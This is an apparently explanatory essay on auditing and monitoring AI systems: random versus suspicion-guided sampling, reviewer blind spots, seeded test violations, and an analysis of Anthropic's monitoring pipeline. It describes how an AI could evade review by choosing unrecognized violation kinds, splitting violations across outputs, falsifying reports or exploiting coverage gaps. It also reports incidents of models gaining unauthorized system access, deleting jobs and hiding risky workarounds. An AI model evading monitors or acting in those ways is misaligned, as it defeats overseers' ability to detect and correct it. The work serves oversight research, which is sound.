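Many violations leave some trace before anyone reviews them. A monitor may flag an output, a user may complain, or an agent may open a file unrelated to its task. Suppose a monitor ranks the 10,000 outputs by suspicion and the overseer draws all 200 audits at random from the top 500. If a given violation has a 50% chance of ranking in the top 500, the overseer has a 20% chance of catching it, compared with 2% under a uniform draw.

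But outputs outside the top 500 have no chance of an audit, so there is no guarantee of detection. An AI whose violations look ordinary would never be caught, whether it disguises them or makes honest mistakes that the monitor doesn't recognize.

The overseer can restore a minimum detection probability by drawing some of the audits uniformly from all the outputs. If 100 of the 200 audits are uniform, every output has at least a 1% chance of an audit, and the probability of detecting at least one of *k* violations is at least 1 − 0.99ᵏ. For 100 violations, this minimum is 63%, compared with 87% if all the audits were uniform. The other 100 audits come from the top 500 outputs, so a violation that the monitor ranks there half the time has about an 11% chance of detection, compared with 2% under a fully uniform draw. For a single violation, the split gives a higher chance of detection than a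 fully uniform draw if the monitor ranks the violation in the top 5% of outputs more than 5% of the time, which means more often than chance.

The guaranteed share can also be allocated according to the harm limits instead of uniformly. In the dollar example, allocating half the audits this way would guarantee an 80% chance of catching $3,250 of damage. Aslam and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for elections, in which the losing candidates choose some precincts for a recount, since they have a strong incentive to look for fraud, and officials draw the rest at random.

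Financial auditors can also use suspicion to improve their estimates without using it to choose the sample. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who wants to estimate what share of a company's money is misstated. An AI system has scored every transaction for likely misstatement, but it learned from other companies' records, so nobody knows how accurate it is on this one. If the auditor knew that every score was close to the truth, it would be best to draw transactions in proportion to value times score. In simulations with scores within 10% of the truth, this needed fewer audits than drawing by value alone.

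When the accuracy of the scores is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues draw transactions by value and use the scores only to correct the estimate. The auditor knows the average score of all the transactions that could have been drawn, so they can tell whether the sample happens to contain unusually suspicious ones. The method adjusts the estimate for this if the scores have matched the audit results so far, and shrinks the adjustment toward zero if they haven't. The stated margin of error is valid either way, though bad scores make the audit somewhat less efficient. An overseer who wants to know how often an AI commits violations could use a monitor's scores in the same way.

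### When the signal works and when it fails

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues measured how much an auditor of outsourced training gains by focusing checks on suspicious steps. For each training step, the provider reports the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and the size of the change to the model's parameters. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers are and puts the top 15% in a high-suspicion group. About 80% of the checks go to that group, and the rest go to steps drawn at random from outside it.

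The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters six times, for 200 steps each, and tampered with five steps in every run. In three runs they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, and nine of the 15 altered steps landed in the high-suspicion group. In the other three they skipped the update, and only one of the 15 landed there. A randomly chosen group of the same size would have contained two or three.

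In each of the learning-rate runs, ten suspicion-guided checks had a 64.0% chance of including an altered step, compared with 22.8% for ten uniform checks. In two of the runs with skipped updates, the guided checks had a 5.2% chance, all of it from the two checks drawn at random. The rule rounds in favour of the suspicious group, so an auditor who makes four checks or fewer draws none at random and loses even that minimum chance.

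To find out how much time this saves, Xia and colleagues calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of drawing an altered step in three 100-step runs of a smaller model. They then timed complete audits of those sizes:

| Altered steps | In the high-suspicion group | Checks, guided | Checks, uniform | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a higher learning rate | 2 | 12 | 37 | −49% |
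| 10 with a higher learning rate | 5 | 6 | 20 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 | 46 | 37 | +38% |

The time savings are smaller than the savings in checks, partly because the auditor has to recompute several earlier steps to check one. All the timings come from audits of the same honest run, so no audit could end early by finding something wrong.

The researchers could choose the right number of checks only because they knew which steps they had altered, whereas a real auditor doesn't know which row of the table applies. An auditor who plans 12 checks to catch a higher learning rate, but faces five skipped updates, has an 11% chance of drawing one of them instead of 90%. Twelve uniform checks would have a 48% chance.

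The provider also writes the reports that determine the ranking, and these can be false even if they are sealed. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reports for the altered steps with ordinary-looking values, none of those steps reached the high-suspicion group, and a 90% chance of detection took 92 checks instead of the 74 needed with a uniform draw. An overseer can avoid false reports by computing suspicion scores from its own logs, but the scores still depend on outputs that the AI produces.

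### What audits reveal about suspicions

Choosing what to audit based on suspicion can reveal what the auditor suspects. An AI that can see which of its outputs reviewers have opened may learn what looks suspicious to them, which it could not learn from a uniform random sample. The problem is more serious when the suspicion comes from a person's report. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider employees who confidentially report concerns about their organization, such as an AI company, to an outside auditor. If an audit follows soon after a report and only a few people knew about the problem, the organization can guess who reported it.

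In their model, the auditor picks one of several organizations in each round. Suppose there are 50 and nobody has reported anything, so each has a 2% chance of being next. If the auditor always audits the organization with the most reports, a single report raises that organization's chance to 100%. If the auditor picks uniformly at random, reports have no influence on the audits, so nobody can learn from the audits who reported or whether anyone did. But an organization with serious problems then waits an average of 50 rounds for its audit, which is more than four years at one audit a month.

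Richter and Kusner prove that an auditor gains little from the compromise of picking at random most of the time and following the reports otherwise. They measure privacy by a number δ. Whatever rule an organization uses to infer from the audits that somebody filed a certain report, its chance of detecting a real report exceeds its chance of a false alarm by at most δ. Under the compromise, the auditor's chance of picking the most-reported organization also exceeds the chance under uniform auditing by at most δ. For 50 organizations and a δ of 10%, that chance is at most 12%, compared with 2% under uniform auditing.

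Their alternative is to add random noise to each organization's running count of reports and audit the one with the highest noisy count. For a δ of 10% over 1,000 rounds, the noise in a count can reach a standard deviation of about 13 reports. One report makes almost no difference to a count this noisy, but an organization with 60 more reports than any other would nearly always be audited next. The protection is weaker for an employee who files several reports, and it depends on the auditor keeping the true counts secret.

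## Violations that pass review unrecognized

The analysis so far assumes that reviewers catch every violation the overseer draws, but real reviewers miss some. A person reading the fortieth transcript of the day may skim past a false figure, and a monitor may pass an answer because its instructions omit the rule that the answer breaks. The recognition probability *d*, the chance that a reviewer identifies a drawn violation, varies with the reviewer, the time available and the kind of violation. How much missed violations weaken the guarantee depends mainly on whether reviewers miss them at random or keep missing the same ones.

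### Random misses and shared blind spots

An audit catches a given violation if the overseer draws it, with probability *p*, and the reviewer then recognizes it, with probability *d*. The violation escapes with probability 1 − *pd*. If each recognition is a separate matter of chance, as the draw is, then *k* violations all escape with probability (1 − *pd*)ᵏ, and

detection probability ≥ 1 − (1 − *pd*)ᵏ

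If reviewers miss violations at random, the effect is the same as lowering the audit rate. An overseer who audits 20% of outputs, with reviewers who recognize 90% of the violations they read, has the same guarantee as one who audits 18% with perfect reviewers. The probability that 50 violations all go undetected is 0.82⁵⁰, or about one in 20,000, so the overseer has a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one.

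This bound holds as long as the next violation a reviewer reads has at least a *d* chance of recognition, whatever happened to the earlier ones. A shared blind spot breaks that condition. Suppose that all the reviewers work from the same list of rules, and that there is a 10% chance that the list omits the rule the AI is breaking. One drawn violation still has a 90% chance of recognition. But if the rule is missing, a reviewer who passes one violation will also pass the next, and so will every colleague with the same list. In that case

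detection probability = *d* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

As the number of violations grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches *d*. With fifty violations the overseer is almost certain to draw at least one, but the chance of detection is only about 90%. For *p* = 20% and *d* = 90%, the two formulas give:

| Violations (*k*) | Random misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
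| 1 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 80.3% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

More auditing can't raise the chance of detection above 90%. Even if an overseer read every output, there would be a 10% chance that nobody on the staff knew what to look for.

Many blind spots are only partial. Suppose reviewers usually recognize 99% of violations, but there is a 10% chance that the AI's violations are of a kind they recognize only 9% of the time. The average recognition rate is still 90%. At a 20% audit rate, the overseer now has a 96% chance of detecting at least one of 50 violations, and a 99.7% chance with 200. Even reviewers who rarely recognize a kind of violation will probably catch one if there are enough violations, so only a complete blind spot puts a fixed limit on the chance of detection.

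### How far reviewers' misses overlap

An average recognition rate of 90% is compatible with either column of the table. An overseer can find out which is closer to the truth by giving several reviewers the same violations and checking whether they miss the same ones.

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for computer code. They had six AI models plant exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 open-source software libraries, and kept the 1,088 bugs for which a prepared input crashed the program. Three AI reviewers, which could both read and run the code, then had to find and repair each bug without seeing that input. A reviewer succeeded if the input no longer caused a crash. The reviewers succeeded on 85%, 88% and 91% of the bugs.

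In the study by Yang and colleagues, 28 bugs escaped all three reviewers. About four would have if the reviewers' misses had been independent within each of the study's three groups of bugs. A reviewer from a second company caught about two thirds of the bugs that a reviewer based on Anthropic's Claude had missed, which would raise the lowest of the three catch rates from 85% to about 95%. If the misses had been unrelated, adding a reviewer that catches 91% of all bugs would have raised it to nearly 99%. A second reviewer is clearly worth having, but multiplying the two miss rates overestimates how many bugs the pair will catch.

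The study defines a catch more strictly than an audit needs to in one respect. The top-scoring reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, rejected most of the changes in which it failed to repair the bug, and in an audit a rejection might be enough to make a person look closer. But when it had repaired the wrong code, its report never mentioned the planted code in about nine out of ten cases, so a person following up could easily conclude that it was a false alarm.

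Some violations go unrecognized because the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. In one set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. For example, an aircraft-maintenance function called for service only once an aircraft had passed its limits for both flight hours and flight cycles, when passing either should have been enough. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across a panel of four AI models from three families, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. Five functions are far too few to estimate a rate for real software. But a reviewer unfamiliar with a convention will presumably keep missing violations of it, however many outputs it checks, unless someone supplies the rule.

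Reviewers who see a monitor's verdict can also miss violations because the monitor missed them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

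The radiologists were rating images rather than auditing an AI, and the suggestions were wrong more often than a good monitor's would be. Still, a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may pass whatever the monitor passed, in which case the human check adds very little. An overseer can avoid this by hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own.

### The violations that reviewers recognize least

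The 90% ceiling applies only if the AI's choice of violation has nothing to do with the reviewers' weaknesses. A strategic AI would choose the kind of violation that reviewers are least likely to recognize. Call the recognition probability for that kind *d*₀. A bound that holds for every strategy has to use this lowest value:

detection probability ≥ 1 − (1 − *pd*₀)ᵏ

For fifty violations, and with misses that are independent within each kind, the bound is:

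| Lowest recognition probability (*d*₀) | 20% of outputs audited | All outputs audited |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 63.6% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 39.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

An average recognition rate can hide a kind of violation that reviewers never recognize. If there are ten kinds of violation, and reviewers recognize nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth never, the average over the ten kinds is 89%. But the strategy-independent bound is zero, because one possible strategy is to commit only violations of the tenth kind.

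An AI may commit violations that reviewers overlook without knowing that they overlook them, and ordinary retraining makes this more likely. If the overseer corrects the AI whenever an audit finds a violation, the recognizable violations gradually disappear and the others remain. After a year, nearly all the remaining violations could be ones that reviewers can't recognize, even though nobody planned this and the audit results improved every month.

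Omissions may be hard for reviewers to recognize. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also notes that omissions may be particularly difficult to find, because the clinician has to realize that something is absent. The same would apply to an AI's summary of a contract that leaves out a penalty clause. A reviewer would have almost no chance of noticing the omission without the contract to compare against the summary.

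An overseer can sometimes preserve a detection guarantee by limiting the harm that unrecognized kinds of violations can cause. If reviewers can't judge whether an agent has chosen the best supplier, a cap on payments still limits the money lost to a bad choice. The overseer can then state the guarantee only for the more harmful kinds, provided that reviewers recognize all of those.

### Looking for something rare

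People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this in 2005 from laboratory experiments on visual search, in which people decide whether each of a series of displays contains a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes this and later work. When at most one display in ten contains a target, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets. A common explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

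In a baggage-screening game with much rarer targets, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The journal article, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

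In one experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants searched for two targets at once, one of which appeared more often. They missed the rarer target more often and took longer to find it. General boredom or tiredness should have affected both targets, so it doesn't fully explain the effect. Reviewers who often find rude answers but almost never find sabotage may likewise stay good at recognizing rudeness but not sabotage.

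Not every study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones. The researchers suggest their task may have been too easy, since participants made few errors overall.

All these participants were looking at pictures, and the figures may be quite different for people who read transcripts. But if recognition did fall from 92% to 27%, the number of violations needed for a 95% chance of detection would rise from 15 to 54, assuming an audit rate of 20% and independent misses. If an AI seldom violates, the overseer would draw fewer of its violations, and reviewers would also recognize a smaller share of the ones drawn.

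Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having people search in pairs. The only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. These bursts also led to more false alarms, which an overseer has to count as well. A reviewer who rejects every output has a recognition probability of 100% but is useless. Even if reviewers wrongly reject only 5% of harmless outputs, 200 audits a week produce about ten false alarms to investigate.

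### Violations spread over several outputs

Some violations are invisible in any single output. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above $1,000, and its AI agent pays a supplier's $1,800 bill in two parts of $900. Each payment looks fine on its own. If the overseer draws each payment independently with probability *p* = 20%, the chance of drawing both is only 4%, and a reviewer would still have to notice that they were for the same bill. For a violation made up of *r* outputs, the chance of drawing all of them is *p*ʳ, which is 0.8% for three outputs.

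The overseer can draw whole tasks instead. If both payments belong to the same task, the chance of drawing both is again 20%. But extra violations in a task don't make it more likely to be drawn, so if fifty violations all fall in three tasks, there is a 51% chance that the overseer draws none of them.

Longer units are also harder to review. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one of the reviewers missed 2% of the bugs in one set of single code changes and 14% in another. It missed 24% in histories of 50 to 199 changes, where nearly every bug spanned at least two changes. These sets differed in other ways too, so the researchers also compared the reviewer's results on the same 143 bugs. It missed 10% when it saw only the relevant changes and 20% when it saw the full history. In practice, a reviewer has to work with the full history because nobody knows in advance which changes are relevant.

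The reviewer can read more than the unit the overseer draws. An overseer could draw single payments and collect all the recent payments to the same supplier for each one. The reviewer can then recognize the split bill if the overseer draws either half, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36%. This takes more reading, and it works only if the overseer knows how the parts of a violation are likely to be connected. For example, payments to different companies with the same owner are harder to match than payments to the same supplier.

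### Recomputation and judgement

How well a reviewer recognizes violations also depends on the type of check. The reviewer can check by *recomputation*, repeating a piece of work and comparing the results, or by *judgement*, reading the output and deciding whether it is acceptable. Recomputation can bring *d* close to 100%, but only for violations that change the result being compared.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, AFTUNE, for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune or run an AI model. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the client hashes of them. The client later chooses some blocks, and a part of the provider's hardware that the provider cannot tamper with repeats their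 calculations. A corrupted block will almost certainly fail this check, so the chance of detection depends on how likely the client is to choose one.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detection for a model with eight billion parameters. If the provider skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of detecting it. Tampering with 10% of the model's parameters at a single step may affect only one block, in which case checking half the blocks has a 50% chance of detecting it. If each block covers half as many layers, the same tampering affects two blocks, and the chance rises to 75%. Smaller blocks help because the check works as well on a small block as on a large one, whereas cutting material into smaller pieces may hide a violation from a human reader.

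One weakness of recomputation is that it must tolerate rounding errors. Different processors can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so AFTUNE has to accept small discrepancies. Jin and colleagues found that, in one common low-precision number format, harmful changes to a model's calculations while it was answering a request could be as small as ordinary rounding errors. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with partial defects. The researchers recommend a more precise format, which makes rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

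AFTUNE tests whether the provider carried out the agreed calculation, and making the check more precise would not extend it to other kinds of violation. If the agreed model gives a user a false answer, recomputation produces the same false answer and the output passes. The check protects a client against a dishonest provider but not against the model's own violations, for which *d* is zero.

A reviewer who uses judgement can object to something that nobody thought to define as a violation, but needs enough information to judge it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening.

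Reviewers can check some AI outputs by recomputing results instead of relying on judgement. When a coding agent reports that its program passed every test, a reviewer can rerun the tests instead of deciding whether the report sounds plausible. When a research agent gives an average, the reviewer can recalculate it from the data. The reviewer still has to judge whether these were the right tests and whether the average answers the question, but can spend the time saved on that.

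### Seeding known violations

Overseers can't estimate *d* from the violations their reviewers found, because the records don't show the ones the reviewers missed. One solution is to place known violations, called *seeded violations*, among the outputs under review and count how many the reviewers find. Jin and colleagues mention a related practice in volunteer computing, in which strangers' computers share a large calculation. Organizers included tasks whose answers they already knew, which reduced the workers' error rate with little overhead.

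AI companies now run a similar test on the monitors that read transcripts of their internal AI agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts that contain harmful actions and check whether the monitors flag them. Later filters may still discard a flagged transcript, or a human reviewer may decide that it is harmless. The recognition probability *d* is the chance that a harmful transcript is flagged, kept and escalated. If a monitor flags 95% of the seeded transcripts, a filter keeps 90% of those and reviewers escalate 80% of the ones they receive, *d* is about 68%. GovAI therefore recommends that companies report how many seeded transcripts reach a human and how many of those the human escalates.

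A set of seeds gives an uncertain estimate of *d*. If reviewers find 45 out of 50, the best estimate is 90%, but an overseer who wants to be 95% confident can only assume that *d* is at least about 80%. If they find all 50, the overseer can assume at least 94%. This uncertainty has little effect on the guarantee when the misses are independent. With ten violations and a 20% audit rate, lowering *d* from 90% to 80% reduces the detection probability from 86% to 83%.

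The overall score doesn't show whether the misses are independent. If ten reviewers each examine the same 50 seeds and find 45, they may all have missed the same five, or each may have missed a different five. The overseer has to compare the results seed by seed to tell which happened. If all ten missed the same five, that would suggest a shared blind spot, and the overseer could look for what those seeds have in common.

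Seeding can also change the rate it is meant to measure. Adding ten seeds to 200 drawn outputs means that nearly 5% of what the reviewers read is a violation, even if the AI has committed none. If people miss rare targets more often, the seeds may keep reviewers alert, much as Wolfe and colleagues' bursts did. But the estimate then applies only while the seeding continues, so an overseer who measures *d* in a test week and then removes the seeds may be relying on a rate that no longer holds. Seeds of one kind may also do little to help reviewers catch violations of another kind, since searchers who were looking for two targets still missed the rarer one more often.

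The main objection to the method is that real violations may not resemble the seeds. GovAI makes this point about the companies' tests, whose results are informative only if the constructed transcripts are similar to what a misbehaving AI would do. Seed writers can include only violations they have thought of. They may also share the reviewers' training and assumptions, which would make them unlikely to invent a kind of violation that the reviewers would never recognize. A missed seed proves that reviewers can overlook that violation, but even if they catch every seed, there may still be an unseeded kind with a *d* of zero.

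An overseer can reduce this problem by having people or AI models from outside the review team try to create seeds that the reviewers will miss. Yang and colleagues' sets of planted bugs were in effect seeds of this kind. An overseer who tested the study's weakest reviewer on only the easiest set would have estimated *d* at about 98%, while the hardest set would have given about 75%. The lower figure is better for a strategy-independent bound, though more inventive seeds might lower it further.

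## What AI companies' published figures imply

Anthropic has published sampling rates and test scores for the monitors that check its employees' AI agents. These figures give rough values of *p* and *d* for a working system. The fullest account is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which came out in April with Claude Mythos Preview. The monitors are also Claude models. They read an agent's work after the agent has acted, so each reading is an audit, with a model as the first reviewer and a person as the last. An output here is one *exchange*, meaning the prompt an agent receives at one step of its task and the reply it writes.

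### Rates from 100% down to 0.02%

Anthropic uses two monitors, and neither covers every employee. The *reasoning monitor* is given only the agent's replies, and only those in which the agent wrote out its reasoning first. It reads all such replies from the most common agent software and 5% of the others that show signs of tool use. The *exchange monitor* is given the prompt and the reply together. It reads 25% of exchanges in which a common agent takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic. It also reads everything the reasoning monitor flags.

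Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on the same system. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the percentages were the same as in April, although the company had moved the exchange monitor to a newer model and applied the lowest rate inconsistently.

If the samples are random and an AI commits all its violations in one class of traffic, the lower bound gives these numbers:

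| Traffic | Sampling rate | Violations for a 95% chance of drawing one | Average number before the first draw, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by common agents | 25% | 11 | 3 |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 | 19 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 | 499 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | about 15,000 | 4,999 |

Sampling at 25% would probably catch, within a day, a violation the AI commits habitually, but sampling at 0.02% would catch only one it commits thousands of times. An overseer who doesn't know where violations will occur has to base any guarantee on the lowest sampling rate, so the 25% rate doesn't help.

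Anthropic is in effect sampling more heavily where the stakes are higher. That is reasonable, but it makes an action by a common coding agent 125 times as likely to be sampled as an exchange from some other internal tool-using program. The other programs get equal protection per unit of harm only if their worst exchange could do no more than 1/125 of the harm of a common coding agent's worst action. This may be true of most of their traffic, but an employee's home-made agent could presumably run the same commands as a standard one.

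Some of the behaviour that worries Anthropic is very rare. Its pipeline found dishonesty about risky workarounds, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 of Mythos Preview's completions. At that frequency, 11 violations take at least 5.5 million completions to accumulate, and 1,500 take 750 million. (The frequency also comes from the monitors, so it leaves out whatever they missed.)

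For the replies that the reasoning monitor reads in full, *p* is 100%, so detection depends only on whether the monitor recognizes misbehavior. It flagged 96% of a set of stealthy conversations from SHADE-Arena, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent pursues a hidden goal alongside its assigned one. It flagged 72% of the single pieces of reasoning that Anthropic had another model write in the role of a misaligned AI. Even 72% is far higher than a one-in-four chance of being sampled, but the monitor works only if the agent writes down something that gives it away. When an agent's reasoning looks innocent, or it acts without writing any, detection depends on the sampling rates in the table.

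### What long transcripts add

The exchange monitor reads more of the common agents' work than the 25% rate suggests. The prompt at each step normally contains the record of the earlier steps, so a monitor that reads step 30 also reads steps 1 to 29. A violation followed by ten more actions therefore appears in eleven exchanges, and the chance that at least one of them is sampled is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or 96%. The chance is 25% only for the last action of a task, and it averages 85% over a task of 20 actions.

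This is why Anthropic could write in April that the exchange monitor covers most prompts from the common agents, even though it reads a quarter of the exchanges. The August commentary gives a lower figure, with about half of the tokens from agent software reaching this monitor at some point.

Long transcripts help much less at the lower sampling rates. At 0.2%, a violation followed by 99 more exchanges has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample, and at 0.02% the chance is 2%.

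A monitor may also miss a case in a long prompt that it would flag in a shorter one. Anthropic tested this with a hard public benchmark of 20 cases, each run three times. The current exchange monitor flagged 87% of them when the case appeared alone. It flagged 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless work before the case, and 32% with another 200,000 tokens after it. Longer prompts therefore raise *p* but lower *d*.

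Suppose the monitor detects a violation 63% of the time when it reads the step containing it and 32% of the time when it reads only a later step. For the violation followed by ten actions, the chance of a flag is 63% if each reading is an independent chance to detect it, and 38% if a monitor that misses it once keeps missing it. Both are well below 96%. The example is pessimistic because ten actions usually produce fewer than 200,000 tokens. Anthropic also points out that the last test resembles its real setup less than the others do, because in the real setup the monitor reads a long transcript many times along the way.

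### From the draw to a human reader

The exchange monitor has to flag a violation in the sample, a second filter has to keep it, and a person has to recognize it before anyone can act on it.

The current exchange monitor does well on most of Anthropic's seeded transcripts. It flagged 94% of the SHADE-Arena attempts where the agent didn't write out its reasoning, 97% of those where it did, and every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. It also flagged all five transcripts that people made in an internal exercise, while an earlier version caught four of them.

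The monitor did worse on transcripts from real work. Anthropic had picked out seven in which a model had behaved recklessly or created a security risk, and the monitor flagged five. Seven cases prove little, but the lower rate is what we would expect if real violations are harder to recognize than seeded ones.

The lowest score, about 0%, was for the best strategy devised by a tester from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitors. A bound that holds for every strategy has to use the lowest recognition probability, so for this monitor the bound is close to zero, however large the sample. Anthropic argues that its models would not find such a strategy unaided, and METR agrees in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. That may well be right, but it relies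 on a judgement about what the models can do, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

The second filter is there to reduce false alarms. The exchange monitor flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, or 10,000 out of a million exchanges. At a rate of one in 500,000, only two of the million would involve the kind of dishonesty described above. The filter discards 95% of the flags, which leaves 500. Software then groups and summarizes the most worrying ones, and researchers look at roughly 30 to 50 a week.

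To test the filter, Anthropic put the five transcripts from the internal exercise into a day of real traffic. Four came through. The whole calculation for a single exchange at the 25% rate is then:

| Stage | Rate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 25% | 25% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 94% | 23.5% |
| Kept by the second filter | 80% | 18.8% |
| Recognized by a person | not published | at most 18.8% |

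If all the misses are independent and the human readers are perfect, a 95% chance of detection takes 15 violations instead of 11, or about 2,000 at the 0.2% rate. If the readers recognize 80% of the violations they read, the 15 rises to 19.

The 80% figure is based on only five transcripts, four of which came through the filter. From that sample, an overseer who wants to be 95% confident can assume only that the filter keeps at least 34% of violations, which raises the number needed for a 95% chance of detection from 15 to 36. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recognition, and it has not run a similar test on the filter that handles the reasoning monitor's flags.

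The assumption that misses are independent is a bigger problem. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focuses on a list of high-risk scenarios that doesn't include accidental deletion. The two misses seem to share a cause, so the filter might also have missed a hundred more such deletions.

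The limit on human review could also cause trouble. If the amount of agent work doubles and the researchers still look at 50 cases a week, any real violation will be mixed in with twice as many false alarms, and the four-out-of-five figure could get worse even if the filter stays the same.

There is no published test of the last stage, but a related process gives a hint. Before and during training, Anthropic uses automated checks to look for flawed training exercises, such as ones a model can pass by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. We would expect people who see mostly false alarms to do this, and the readers at the end of the monitoring pipeline may see mostly false alarms too.

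### Gaps in coverage

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors don't cover some agent use at all, and that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict which use goes unmonitored. It argues that these gaps are probably more like a "fixed reduction in classifier recall" (recall is the share of violations that a monitor flags) than a weakness the model would exploit.

The argument is sound as long as violations are no more likely inside the gaps than outside. Suppose the monitors cover 80% of agent use and sample a quarter of what they cover. If an AI doesn't take the gaps into account, each of its violations then has a 20% chance of being inspected instead of 25%. Reaching a 95% chance of inspecting at least one violation takes 14 violations instead of 11, an increase a company can easily tolerate.

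If the AI knows where the gaps are and commits violations only there, the probability of inspection is zero, however many it commits. The limit on what a leaked bit can do doesn't help here, because a gap has no random draw whose result could leak. If the AI learns a single fact, such as that nobody logs a certain program, it can commit as many violations as that program allows without being inspected.

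Uncertainty about what the AI knows limits the chance of detection, just as a blind spot in the reviewers does. If there is a 10% chance that the AI can predict the gaps in audit coverage, and it would use them if it could, then sampling more of the covered traffic cannot raise the chance of detection above 90%.

Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses of its monitoring, and Mythos Preview and earlier models didn't name the real ones. This is some evidence that the models don't know them, but a model that meant to exploit a weakness would have a reason not to mention it, and a model that doesn't know of one now could later read about it in a prompt. Anthropic therefore leaves the details out of the public report, and it admits that its safeguards depend to a significant extent on obscurity.

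But the argument can also fail when the AI doesn't know where the gaps are, if violations happen to be most common there. In April, Anthropic wrote that the monitors did not cover most evaluations. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, all during cybersecurity evaluations in an outside partner's environment. The partner's setup had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

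In its August account, Anthropic says its monitoring work had a gap around evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It also says cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce this sort of behaviour, because they reward persistence and getting around obstacles, and because testers run them thousands of times.

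Violations can be concentrated in uncovered work even if no model knows that the work is uncovered. In the example with 80% coverage, suppose that nine in ten violations occur in the uncovered fifth because the riskiest work is there. The average probability that a violation is inspected is then 2.5%, not 20%, and a 95% chance of inspecting at least one takes 119 violations. To treat a gap as a fixed loss of recall, an overseer has to know both how much work is uncovered and how dangerous it is.

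Random sampling can do little to detect events this rare, as the search for further incidents shows. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the original three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It had relied on an AI agent to search for these transcripts, and the agent missed a set that should have been included. The missing transcripts turned up in August, when staff were assembling material for METR, and contained a fourth incident, from January.

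Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. If each incident is counted as one transcript, a 25% random sample of the 481 million would have had a 68% chance of including at least one of the four, and a 0.2% sample would have had less than a 1% chance. The wider search worked because Anthropic already knew what to look for, and because a model can hardly break into a system on the internet without leaving an address in the transcript.

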